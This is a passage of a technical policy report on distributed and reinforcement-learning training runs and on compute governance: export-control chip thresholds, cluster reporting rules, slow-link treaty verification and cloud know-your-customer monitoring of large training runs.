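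They also simulated failures on 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average. With eight learners, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue without the failed chips. A 5-billion-parameter model scored about the same on tests with either method. The results for a million chips are projections, because the real training used only on the order of a thousand chips and the largest model in these experiments had 9 billion parameters.

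The same design can use spare capacity that comes and goes, as spot machines do. In one test, the number of learners rose from four to 16 for part of the run, as if extra chips had become free overnight. This cut training time by 38% without lowering test scores, compared with a 20% cut for ordinary data parallelism.

Google DeepMind (2026) also reports using the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions connected at 2 to 5 Gbps. Those speeds were similar to INTELLECT-1's, but Google didn't have to deal with servers from 30 sponsors.

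### Large sites on dedicated fibre

A company that can afford its own fibre may not need low-communication training. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical run across 23 sites in the eastern United States that would combine their gradients after every batch, as in ordinary data parallelism. Each site would be near a gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and hold about 3.7 million GPUs. They could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

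The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token. Each batch contains 1.1 billion tokens and takes about 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for each exchange, so communication would lengthen training by at most about 5%, even if none of it overlapped with calculation. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the 4,800-kilometre ring. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits, which takes 0.19 seconds to send at 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) a second. The total is about 0.22 seconds, just under the limit.

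Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centres and $150 billion for the servers. Nvidia has tested training across sites on a smaller scale, with a 340-billion-parameter model trained at two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to build single sites for as long as they can get the power, because one site is simpler to run.

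Splitting a run this way would make it easier to find enough electricity, but would hardly help to hide the run, because even the smallest of the 23 sites would hold about 110,000 GPUs.

### How quickly internet-based runs are growing

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. The largest internet-based runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the one that trained Grok 4. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up in 2031, after about five and a half years.

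Covenant-72B also used about a thousandth of Grok 4's compute. It came out about 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute, which amounts to growth of nearly fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but they give some reason to doubt that 20-fold growth will continue.

More compute hasn't always produced a better model. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, was trained with about five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, the available version did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven benchmarks.

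The hardware gap may also be wider than Epoch AI estimated. It put the throughput of the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 operations a second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. Lidin and colleagues' batch size implies only about 9 × 10^16 for a full round of 20 peers, which would make the gap about 3,500-fold.

To estimate how far such networks could grow, Epoch AI looks at earlier projects that pooled computers. At its peak speed, Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, could have delivered about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for an AI site that could train a model using 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks internet-based runs are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, mainly because their organisers would struggle to gather enough chips.

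Internet-based training runs are much closer to the legal compute thresholds than to the frontier. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the compute used in such runs grows 20-fold a year from March 2026, one would reach that threshold in spring 2027, or in early 2028 if growth is fivefold.

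## INTELLECT-2: reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from scores on its own answers, usually follows pretraining. In May 2025 Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model whose RL training ran mostly on scattered machines.

### Generating, scoring and updating

*DORA* (2026), a design for an RL system, divides each training step into three stages. First, a large group of machines, here called generators, uses the current model to attempt tasks. Software then scores the attempts, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. Finally, a smaller group of machines, the trainer, adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The generators download the new weights and the cycle repeats.

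In each INTELLECT-2 step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems, and the trainer compared each answer with the other 15 for that problem, a method called GRPO. If all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, the comparison provided no training signal, so the software discarded the group and had the generators produce more answers.

Each generator downloads the weights, works for several minutes without needing data from the others, and sends back text. If the 4,096 answers in a step averaged 10,000 tokens, at four bytes per token, the whole pool would send back about 160 megabytes. The weights were 62 gigabytes, and every generator needed its own copy. *RollArt* (2025), which studies RL for models that use tools, also finds that weight updates account for most of the communication overhead between stages.

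### How old the weights may be

In synchronous RL, the trainer waits for the last attempt to finish, and the generators then wait for new weights. Some attempts are much longer than others, so many machines sit idle. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this idle time as the main reason for asynchronous training, which keeps both groups of machines working all the time. Generators keep producing attempts with weights that are a few versions old while the trainer learns from attempts that have already arrived, and new weights can be sent in the background.

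*DORA* writes the limit on age as:

trainer's version − generator's version ≤ K

K is the largest allowed gap, in steps. The gap needs a limit because an old attempt comes from an earlier model. The trainer can correct for this using the ratio of each token's probability under the current model to its probability under the older one. But as the two models drift apart, some of these ratios become extreme, and a few tokens can dominate an update.

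How large K can be depends on the training method. Before the main run, Prime Intellect tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model with weights up to four steps old, and its scores rose as fast as in synchronous training. In *GAC* (2026), ordinary GRPO got worse as the weights aged and collapsed at 32 steps, but a modified version stayed stable. With weights 16 steps old, the modified version averaged 53.7% on reasoning tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 53.8% for synchronous training. *COPC* (2026) reports stable training at 64 steps, 1.7 times as fast as a synchronous baseline. Both results come from the methods' developers. The meaning of "step" also varies between papers. One step of INTELLECT-2 contained eight optimizer updates, so weights two steps old were 16 updates behind.

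A stricter limit on staleness gives the trainer fresher data but makes machines wait. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that attempts age both while a generator writes them and while they wait in a queue, so faster links solve only part of the problem.

### The INTELLECT-2 run

The base model was QwQ-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba that had already been trained extensively with RL. The trainer ran on a trusted central cluster, but anyone could contribute a generator. According to Epoch AI, the pool included more than 800 machines. *INTELLECT-2*, the paper on the run, acknowledges 18 contributors, most of them by online names, and doesn't identify who owned or rented the hardware. Contributors could have used rented machines, since the software ran on virtual machines as well as physical ones.

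The trainer cut new weights into pieces and sent these to relay servers, so generators could start downloading before a relay had the complete set. Generators chose relays at random to avoid all using the same one, but favoured those that had been fast and reliable. Each generator then checked that its copy was intact. If the copy was damaged, the generator skipped to the next version, because a second download would probably have finished too late to be useful. Sending the weights to all generators took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mbps.

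A dishonest contributor could save money by running a smaller model or cutting answers short. To catch this, each generator recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A validator ran the finished text through the real model and compared the results. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating because the validator could process all the tokens together instead of writing them one by one. Recording the fingerprints slowed generators by only about 1%. The validators also confirmed that contributors had worked on their assigned problems instead of picking easier ones. Contributors who failed a check lost their place in the pool. The generators reported their own scores, and the paper describes only a check that these fell within a permitted range.

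In the longer of the two main experiments, collecting a full batch of checked answers took another 29 minutes after the 14-minute broadcast. The total of 43 minutes is about two of the trainer's 21-minute steps, so the run used weights two steps old, and the trainer was seldom idle.

The paper gives the ratio of generation to training compute as 4.5 to 1 in one place and about 4 to 1 in another. It describes the first as a ratio of FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with the usual estimates of compute per token. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six, so a ratio of 4 to 1 would require generating 12 tokens for every token used in training. Discarded answers explain some of the extra generation. The ratio may also reflect the capacity of the machines more than the arithmetic they did, since machines generating answers spend much of their time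 waiting for data from memory.

The gains over the base model were small:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one extra problem solved. The model also did not learn to keep to a requested answer length, which was one of the goals. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the modest gains to QwQ's earlier RL and suggests that a different base model or better tasks would help. Although the run is good evidence that the logistics work, it is weak evidence that training on scattered machines can make a model much better.

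### Sending 64 gigabytes of weights

A model with 32 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 64 gigabytes, or 512 gigabits. The table shows how long it takes to send, compared with the 22 minutes between updates in INTELLECT-2's shorter experiment.

| Link | Time to send 64 GB | Training steps that pass meanwhile | Time with 100-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbps | 85 minutes | 3.9 | 51 seconds |
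| 1 Gbps | 8.5 minutes | 0.4 | 5 seconds |
| 100 Gbps | 5 seconds | under 0.01 | 0.05 seconds |

Over a 100 Mbps link, the weights are almost four steps old before a generator can start using them. At 1 Gbps, they arrive well before the next update. A link 100 times faster would save only eight more minutes, which asynchronous training would mostly hide anyway. Ordinary cloud networking is therefore fast enough for generators in a run like this one.

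Slow connections are a bigger problem for runs with shorter steps. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a 16-gigabyte model whose generators produce text for 45 seconds at a time. The weights take 1.3 seconds to send over a fast data-centre network, but would take 128 seconds at 1 Gbps, nearly three times as long as producing the text.

Compression removes most of this problem. Each RL update changes the model only slightly, so the trainer can send just the differences. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that this reduces the data sent by a factor of up to about 100, with no loss of accuracy, because the generators reconstruct exactly the same weights.

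It also cuts data charges. If the relay servers' cloud provider charges two cents a gigabyte for outgoing data, each full copy costs $1.28. One generator that downloads a copy every 22 minutes would add about $3.50 an hour, more than the $2 an hour assumed earlier for renting an H100. With 100-fold compression, the charge falls to about 3.5 cents an hour.

### Composer 2: a commercial run over cloud storage

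Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has since used similar methods on a much larger model. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Cursor continued pretraining the model on code and then ran large-scale RL. The cloud provider Fireworks AI supplied the generators in clusters across the United States and Europe.

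At two bytes per parameter, the full model would be about 2.1 terabytes and take 4.6 hours to send at 1 Gbps. After every step, Cursor uploaded only the compressed changes to the weights, a few gigabytes, to Amazon's S3 storage. Five gigabytes would take 40 seconds on the same link. Each cluster downloaded the changes and rebuilt the model without any direct connection to the trainer. Generators could also switch to newer weights in the middle of an attempt, so the later part came from a more recent model. Some services failed partly or completely during the run, often without stopping the training job.

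Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own programming benchmark, up from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5, and 61.7 on the public Terminal-Bench, up from 47.3. Continued pretraining contributed to both gains, so they don't measure the effect of RL alone. The gains are still much larger than INTELLECT-2's, and they came from a run that rented its generators.

### What still needs a fast network

The GPUs that update the model are still tightly coupled. INTELLECT-2's trainer split the weights, gradients and optimizer state across its GPUs. Composer 2's trainer also split individual layers and long texts across GPUs. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect put the trainer and the generators in the same cluster.

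The trainer can be small, however. If answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the training for one INTELLECT-2 step would take about 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP. Fifteen H100s could do that in 22 minutes at 400 trillion useful operations a second each. Two of the servers AWS rents out on its fast network would provide enough H100s.

Generators need enough memory for the whole model, but not for gradients or optimizer state. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte H100 with limited room for working data. Kimi K2.5 would take up about 520 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, so each generator would need most of an eight-H100 server.

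RL also has to start from an already capable model, which someone has to pretrain. Cursor and Prime Intellect could avoid that expense only because Moonshot and Alibaba had released their pretrained models. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute and the Colossus 2 data centre.

### The share of compute spent on reinforcement learning

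RL used to be a tiny part of training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million GPU-hours in total, of which 5,000, or about 0.2%, went to all post-training, including RL.

The share has since risen sharply, but good figures are scarce. xAI said it spent ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025), a second-hand summary, reports that xAI spent equal amounts on pretraining and RL. Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) says OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all on the base model GPT-4o, which would mean the gains came from later training. Cursor says 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into additional training and RL on top of Kimi K2.5, but doesn't separate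 the two. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the public data on RL scaling thin.

A training stage's share of GPU time can also differ from its share of FLOP. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for RL. At the midpoints, a GPU-hour of RL performs half as many operations as a GPU-hour of pretraining. If xAI did split Grok 4's GPU time equally between pretraining and RL, RL would account for about a third of the total 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which would exceed California's threshold on its own.

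A rule that counted only pretraining would have left out almost nothing in 2024, but it could now leave out a large part of a model's training. A developer could pretrain with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, add the same amount of RL and exceed the EU threshold by 40%, even though the pretraining alone would fall below it. Regulators also have to decide whether generating attempts counts as training. Excluding it would leave out about four-fifths of INTELLECT-2's RL compute, based on the paper's ratio.

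Rules that depend on detecting one large cluster face a different problem. Suppose RL takes half of a model's GPU time, and generators take four-fifths of that. Then 40% of the work could move to scattered machines, but the other 60% would still need fast networks, so a frontier run would hardly become easier to hide. Scattering the work matters more when a developer starts from an open model, because then only a few servers may need a fast network.

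Clark (2025), writing about INTELLECT-2, suggested that loose federations could pool their hardware and become a new kind of AI developer. Ege Erdil was more cautious, telling Transformer that researchers still understood RL less well than pretraining. Later evidence supports a narrower version of Clark's point. Composer 2's generators were spread over two continents, but its developer was a single company with a commercial supplier rather than a federation.

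Generators are also hard to tell apart from machines that serve a finished model to customers, because both download weights and produce text. Fireworks AI says it reused its production systems for Composer 2's training.

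## Rules that used network speed to single out training hardware

In 2022 and 2023 the US government wrote two rules that used the speed of links to decide which hardware they covered. Both relied on the fact that tightly coupled training needs fast connections and most other computing does not. The first rule, which restricted chip sales to China, used the speed of a single chip's links. The second, which required organisations to report large clusters, used the speed of the network between machines.

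### The 600 GB/s limit of 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that decides which exports need a licence, introduced chip controls in October 2022. Its stated aim was to limit China's use of advanced computing for military modernisation, intelligence and surveillance. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip met both of two tests. First, its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to be at least 4,800. Second, its "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" to chips other than volatile memory had to be at least 600 gigabytes a second (Arent Fox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022).

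The limit was 300 gigabytes a second in each direction, or 2,400 Gbps. Each GPU in Meta's Llama 3.1 cluster had a 400 Gbps connection to the network outside its server, a sixth of the limit. The limit therefore affected the links inside a server, such as Nvidia's NVLink, but not the network between servers.

Because a chip had to meet both tests, a manufacturer could avoid the rule by failing either one. Nvidia's A100 met both, with a score of 4,992 and 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but only 400 GB/s. The H100 has 900 GB/s, and its Chinese version, the H800, again had 400. Both were legal. (The 2022 rule also had a lower tier, which mattered for countries such as Iran and North Korea. There, according to Berkeley Lab, either 8 trillion operations a second or 150 GB/s was enough, so slower links alone would not have helped.)

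### What replaced it in 2023

The Bureau concluded that such chips could still provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes it. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was removing interconnect bandwidth as a test. (In the rule itself, one Bureau of Industry and Security reply to a public comment says that it "retains this parameter", but that contradicts the announcement and the thresholds that followed.)

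The revised rule uses two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) kept the scale of the earlier speed test but defined the calculation more precisely, because companies had complained that "operations" had no consistent meaning. Performance density divides TPP by the area of the chip:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates a second × bit length

performance density = TPP / chip area in mm²

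A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, so the formula has a factor of two. The area includes only logic made with modern, non-planar transistors. An H800 performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers and has an area of 814 mm². Its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800, and dividing that by the area gives a performance density of about 19.4.

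Export Compliance Daily lists the thresholds. The upper band covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower band covers two further groups:

- a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) created a procedure for exporting data-centre chips in the lower band, under which exporters notified the agency and waited 25 days for any objection.

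| Chip | TPP | Performance density | NVLink bandwidth | Restricted in 2022 | Restricted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | no | yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | yes | yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | no | no |

The density test deals with a different workaround, in which buyers replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the changes were meant to stop this. If Nvidia cut an A100 design in half, each half would have a TPP of about 2,500, but its density would still be 6.0, so it would remain in the upper band.

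Nvidia responded with the H20, which falls just outside both bands. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and the full 900 GB/s of NVLink. The 2022 rule had encouraged Nvidia to sell fast chips with slower links, whereas the 2023 rule encouraged it to sell slower chips with fast links. The US government then made link speed a criterion again, without a minimum arithmetic speed. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that the government had begun to require a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

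### DeepSeek-V3 on chips with slower links

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s and published the details in December 2024, which makes the run a good test of the 2022 limit. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold.

The company's technical report gives a usable NVLink speed of 160 gigabytes a second in each direction. The export limit had not slowed the connections between servers, where each GPU had an InfiniBand link of 50 gigabytes a second (400 Gbps), the same speed as in Meta's cluster and AWS's P5 servers.

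Slower links inside the server mainly hurt tensor parallelism. In the Llama 3.1 example, tensor-parallel traffic took about half a second per step over an H100's NVLink. Over an H800's nominal 200 gigabytes a second each way, it would take 1.2 seconds, making a six-second step about 11% longer. This slowdown is an inconvenience that a developer can make up for by renting or buying a few more chips.

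DeepSeek avoided even that drawback by training without tensor parallelism. It split the model into a 16-stage pipeline and used expert parallelism, which suits models that activate only some of their parameters. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 contain 256 specialised blocks called experts, and a small router picks eight of them for each token. Each of these layers has its experts spread across 64 GPUs in eight servers, so the GPUs constantly send tokens to one another and collect the results.

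Several choices kept this traffic manageable:

- The router could send a token to experts in at most four servers. A token crossed the network once per server, and NVLink then passed it to the right GPUs. NVLink was 3.2 times as fast as the network, so it could deliver each token to about three experts per server without becoming the bottleneck.
- A pipeline schedule called DualPipe ran the forward pass of one micro-batch alongside the backward pass of another, so one could compute while the other communicated. It required two copies of some parameters.
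- DeepSeek wrote its own communication software and reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units to run it.
- Tokens travelled to the experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic. Much of the arithmetic also used 8-bit numbers.

Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on the full cluster. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours. Each GPU averaged about 340 trillion useful operations a second, against about 400 trillion for Llama 3.1 on H100s. This comparison is loose, because the two models have different designs and DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic should be faster. But it suggests that the slower links reduced DeepSeek's training speed somewhat and required a good deal of engineering work, without preventing a run of this size. Some of DeepSeek's techniques would also have been useful on unrestricted H100s, so not all of them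 were responses to the export rule.

The run would have failed on a slow network between servers. For each token, GPUs send 7,168 numbers to each of up to four servers, at one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back, in 58 layers and in both the forward and backward passes. The total is up to 10 megabytes per token. At the run's average of about 1,500 tokens a second per GPU, each GPU would send about 15 gigabytes a second. The InfiniBand network could carry that, but eight GPUs sharing a 100 Gbps connection would have only a tenth of the bandwidth needed.

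DeepSeek used a dedicated cluster, not a commodity cloud. The widely quoted cost of $5.576 million is the GPU-hours it used multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, and it leaves out earlier research and experiments. A customer could get the same number of GPUs and the same network speed through AWS's self-service reservations of H100 servers, subject to the availability problems described earlier.

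### The cluster definition in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 measured whole clusters instead of chips. Organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power to the government. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the order covered machines that met three conditions:

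- they were physically co-located in a single data centre
- data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them, directly or through other machines
- together they had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second for AI training

The 2022 chip rule had already used location in a similar way. According to KPMG, it defined a supercomputer partly by the computing capacity within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly the volume of a room 20 metres square and three metres high. A note from the Bureau of Industry and Security described a typical supercomputer as having thousands of "closely coupled" cores.

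An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it takes about 101,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations a second. With 8-bit numbers, the peak doubles and the count falls to about 50,500. The order did not specify a number format, so an owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued that they were above or below the threshold. About 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would be enough at 8 bits. The table uses 16-bit peak speeds.

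| Hardware | Peak operations a second | Share of 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 112 H100s at several sites | 1.1 × 10^17 | 0.1% |
| Falcon-180B, 4,096 A100s | 1.3 × 10^18 | 1.3% |
| AWS self-service maximum, 2,048 H100s | 2.0 × 10^18 | 2% |
| AWS UltraCluster, 20,000 H100s | 2.0 × 10^19 | 20% |
| Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1, about 24,000 H100s | 2.4 × 10^19 | 24% |
| Stargate Abilene, equivalent to 1,019,000 H100s | 1.0 × 10^21 | 1,000% |

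Only Abilene would have been covered, even if the other figures were doubled for 8-bit numbers. The definition fit the giant sites that OpenAI and Anthropic now rent, but missed everything that a customer could reserve without negotiating and many large contracted clusters. Its computing limit was also high compared with the order's reporting threshold for most models, 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilization, a cluster exactly at the limit would perform that much training in 29 days, and one with a third of the capacity would need about three months.

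The capacity test therefore determined, almost on its own, which clusters had to be reported. Any training cluster of 100,000 H100s has networking far above 100 Gbit/s. The network test could still cause confusion, because the order did not specify whether the figure applied to a chip or a server. Each server used to train Falcon-180B had 400 Gbit/s of networking, but only 50 Gbit/s per GPU. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed raising the figure to 300 Gbit/s, but the rule never took effect.

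Co-location created a larger gap. Suppose a developer placed 50,000 H100s at each of three sites and joined them with dedicated fibre. Each site would stay just under 10^20 even on the 8-bit count. Together they could perform about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The developer would have had to report the model, but nobody would have had to report the clusters. Runs such as INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B fell outside all three conditions, although they were so small that this hardly mattered. (The remote access rule of November 2026, covered in its own section, has an aggregate threshold.)

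President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that the order still showed that such reporting is administratively workable, but concedes that nobody tested whether the reports would be complete if companies tried to hide something. Like the EU thresholds, the order relied on figures that companies supplied themselves.

### Using slow links to verify that nobody is training

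Under a newer proposal, inspectors would restrict a data centre to slow links so that it could not take part in a large training run, rather than use fast links to find training hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) developed the idea for a possible treaty that would ban training above an agreed size but let countries keep running finished models.

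One proposal would divide a data centre into pods of 128 H100s. Links within a pod would stay fast, since large models need them to run efficiently. Each pod's connection to the rest of the world would be limited to 1 Mbit/s, which is 100,000 times slower than the networking threshold in Executive Order 14110. Inspectors and security cameras would monitor the cables and switches. The owner would not have to reveal its code, data or model weights, whereas most other ways of verifying a workload would require this.

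The limit works because text takes up far less space than gradients. Scher and Thiergart use Llama 3.1 405B as their example:

| Traffic in or out of one pod | Data rate |
|---|---|
| Gradients, ordinary training | 131 GB/s |
| Gradients, low-communication training | 13.1 MB/s |
| Proposed limit | 125 KB/s |
| Text going into a finished model | 85 KB/s |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 1.5 million. The second row assumes that pods exchange updates a hundredth as often and compress them 100-fold, which shrinks the gap to a factor of about 150. The proposed limit would still make training about 100 times slower. A pod could train on its own, but at 400 trillion useful operations a second per GPU, it would need about six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

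Pipeline parallelism would not easily get around the limit either. In Scher and Thiergart's example of a model spread over 128 pods, only 12.5 tokens a second could pass between stages, or 1,250 with 100-fold compression. Llama 3.1's training processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

The main objection is that low-communication training methods keep improving. Kryś and colleagues argue that these methods have already made some interconnects much less important, and suggest focusing export controls on memory speed and networking inside servers instead. The objection is decisive against a limit anywhere near ordinary network speeds. Covenant-72B's participants each downloaded about 38 gigabytes per round. At 1 Gbps, that takes about five minutes, which would lengthen a 20-minute training period by only about a quarter.

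At 1 Mbit/s, the same download would take three and a half days, and the run would have been about 240 times slower, even with stronger compression than Scher and Thiergart assumed. The method that evades a 100 Gbit/s test therefore does not yet evade a 1 Mbit/s one. Reducing traffic another 100-fold would be enough if the limit stayed at 1 Mbit/s. Inspectors might be able to lower that limit, because the estimate allows 17 bits per token and text compresses to much less.

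Reinforcement learning is a more immediate problem because most of its computing consists of generating text, which the limit allows. With 100-fold compression, an update to INTELLECT-2's 32-billion-parameter model would reach a pod in 85 minutes at 1 Mbit/s. By then the weights would be about four training steps old, a delay that did no harm in Prime Intellect's test on a smaller model. Sending back the answers would be easy, since a single pod's connection could carry the text from the whole INTELLECT-2 pool in the 22 minutes between steps. Only the trainer would have to exceed the limit, and it could be as small as two servers. Larger models are harder to update this way. Cursor sent roughly five gigabytes of compressed changes after each step of Composer 2, which would take 11 hours at the same speed. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the limits may fail if developers come to use most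 of their training compute to generate data.

The limit also needs exceptions. Loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod at 1 Mbit/s would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest switching briefly to a fast connection, perhaps every 48 hours. A cheating operator could use those periods to exchange gradients. But at Llama 3.1's pace, the exchanges would be about 28,000 training steps apart, and the low-communication experiments Scher and Thiergart cite went at most 500 steps between exchanges. Models that produce images or video might need more bandwidth all the time, and would require separate pods with closer supervision.

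A hidden radio is another risk, because one with the speed of a 5G phone could be enough to connect a pod to a training run. Inspectors might have to enclose each pod in a metal cage that blocks signals. They would also need to watch the supply of network equipment and know where all the other chips were. Scher and Thiergart still rate the method as highly feasible within two years, because it needs little new technology. Ansari argues that verification hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because making tampering impossible is unrealistic. Cables and switches suit that standard fairly well. But a country that decided to leave the treaty could restore the fast links by changing its network equipment, and would then have a working training cluster.

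## Cloud providers as monitors of large training runs

A cloud provider can tell from its own order records that a customer has rented ten thousand accelerators, so several researchers have proposed that governments require providers to identify their largest customers and report large training runs. By contrast, restricting a data centre's links, as Scher and Thiergart propose, would require a treaty and inspectors.

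### The know-your-customer proposal

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowed the idea from banking. American banks must identify their customers, find out who owns or controls them and report suspicious activity. Under the proposal, US cloud providers would do much the same for any customer whose total compute passed a threshold, set at first near the amount used to train GPT-4. A provider would have to:

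- check the customer's registration, directors and tax number
- identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it
- ask what the compute is for, and look into anyone the customer sublets it to
- report customers who match a government list of risk factors, such as unexplained funding or an unusually large order
- keep records of the customers it accepted and refused

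The provider would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because frontier developers used far more compute than anyone else. That assumption is less safe now that a run at the EU threshold costs about $14 million. In 2023, they put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million.

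Banking history also suggests that such duties do little without enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting law and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and so did customers' attempts to avoid being reported.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) developed the proposal further by describing four jobs for a provider: protecting customers' models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers claim and cutting off those who break the rules. Providers would keep most records to themselves, but would pass information to the government if they suspected a violation or if the law required a report.

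### Controlling access instead of chips

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) argued that governments can control cloud access more precisely than exported chips. Once a chip has left the country, the exporting government has little control over who owns it next and none over how it is used. A buyer can also combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider, by contrast, can measure how much each customer uses, refuse particular customers and end the service at any time. Heim and Egan therefore advised against barring whole countries from the cloud. They preferred to deny compute above a set threshold to organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that face export restrictions, and to tighten the rules if new risks appeared.

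This flexibility has limits, because ending the service stops further training but does not recover a checkpoint the customer has already downloaded. The provider or the government also has to notice the problem first. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes how Shenzhen University used restricted Nvidia chips through AWS. This became public only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

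### What a provider can observe

Providers already collect a good deal of information for billing and maintenance, and can do so without reading a customer's code or data. The table is based mainly on Heim and colleagues' survey of the information available to providers.

| Information | What it indicates | How far a provider can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | who the customer is | customers can falsify much of it |
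| Number and type of accelerators, hours rented | the most compute the customer could have used | very hard to falsify |
| Network layout | which chips could work on one job | the provider controls the network |
| Power draw | how hard the chips are working | costly to disguise |
| Traffic between servers and to the outside | which servers work together, and whether they are training or serving users | costly to disguise |
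| Activity counters on the chips | how many operations the chips performed | costly to disguise, but hard to collect if the customer controls all the software |

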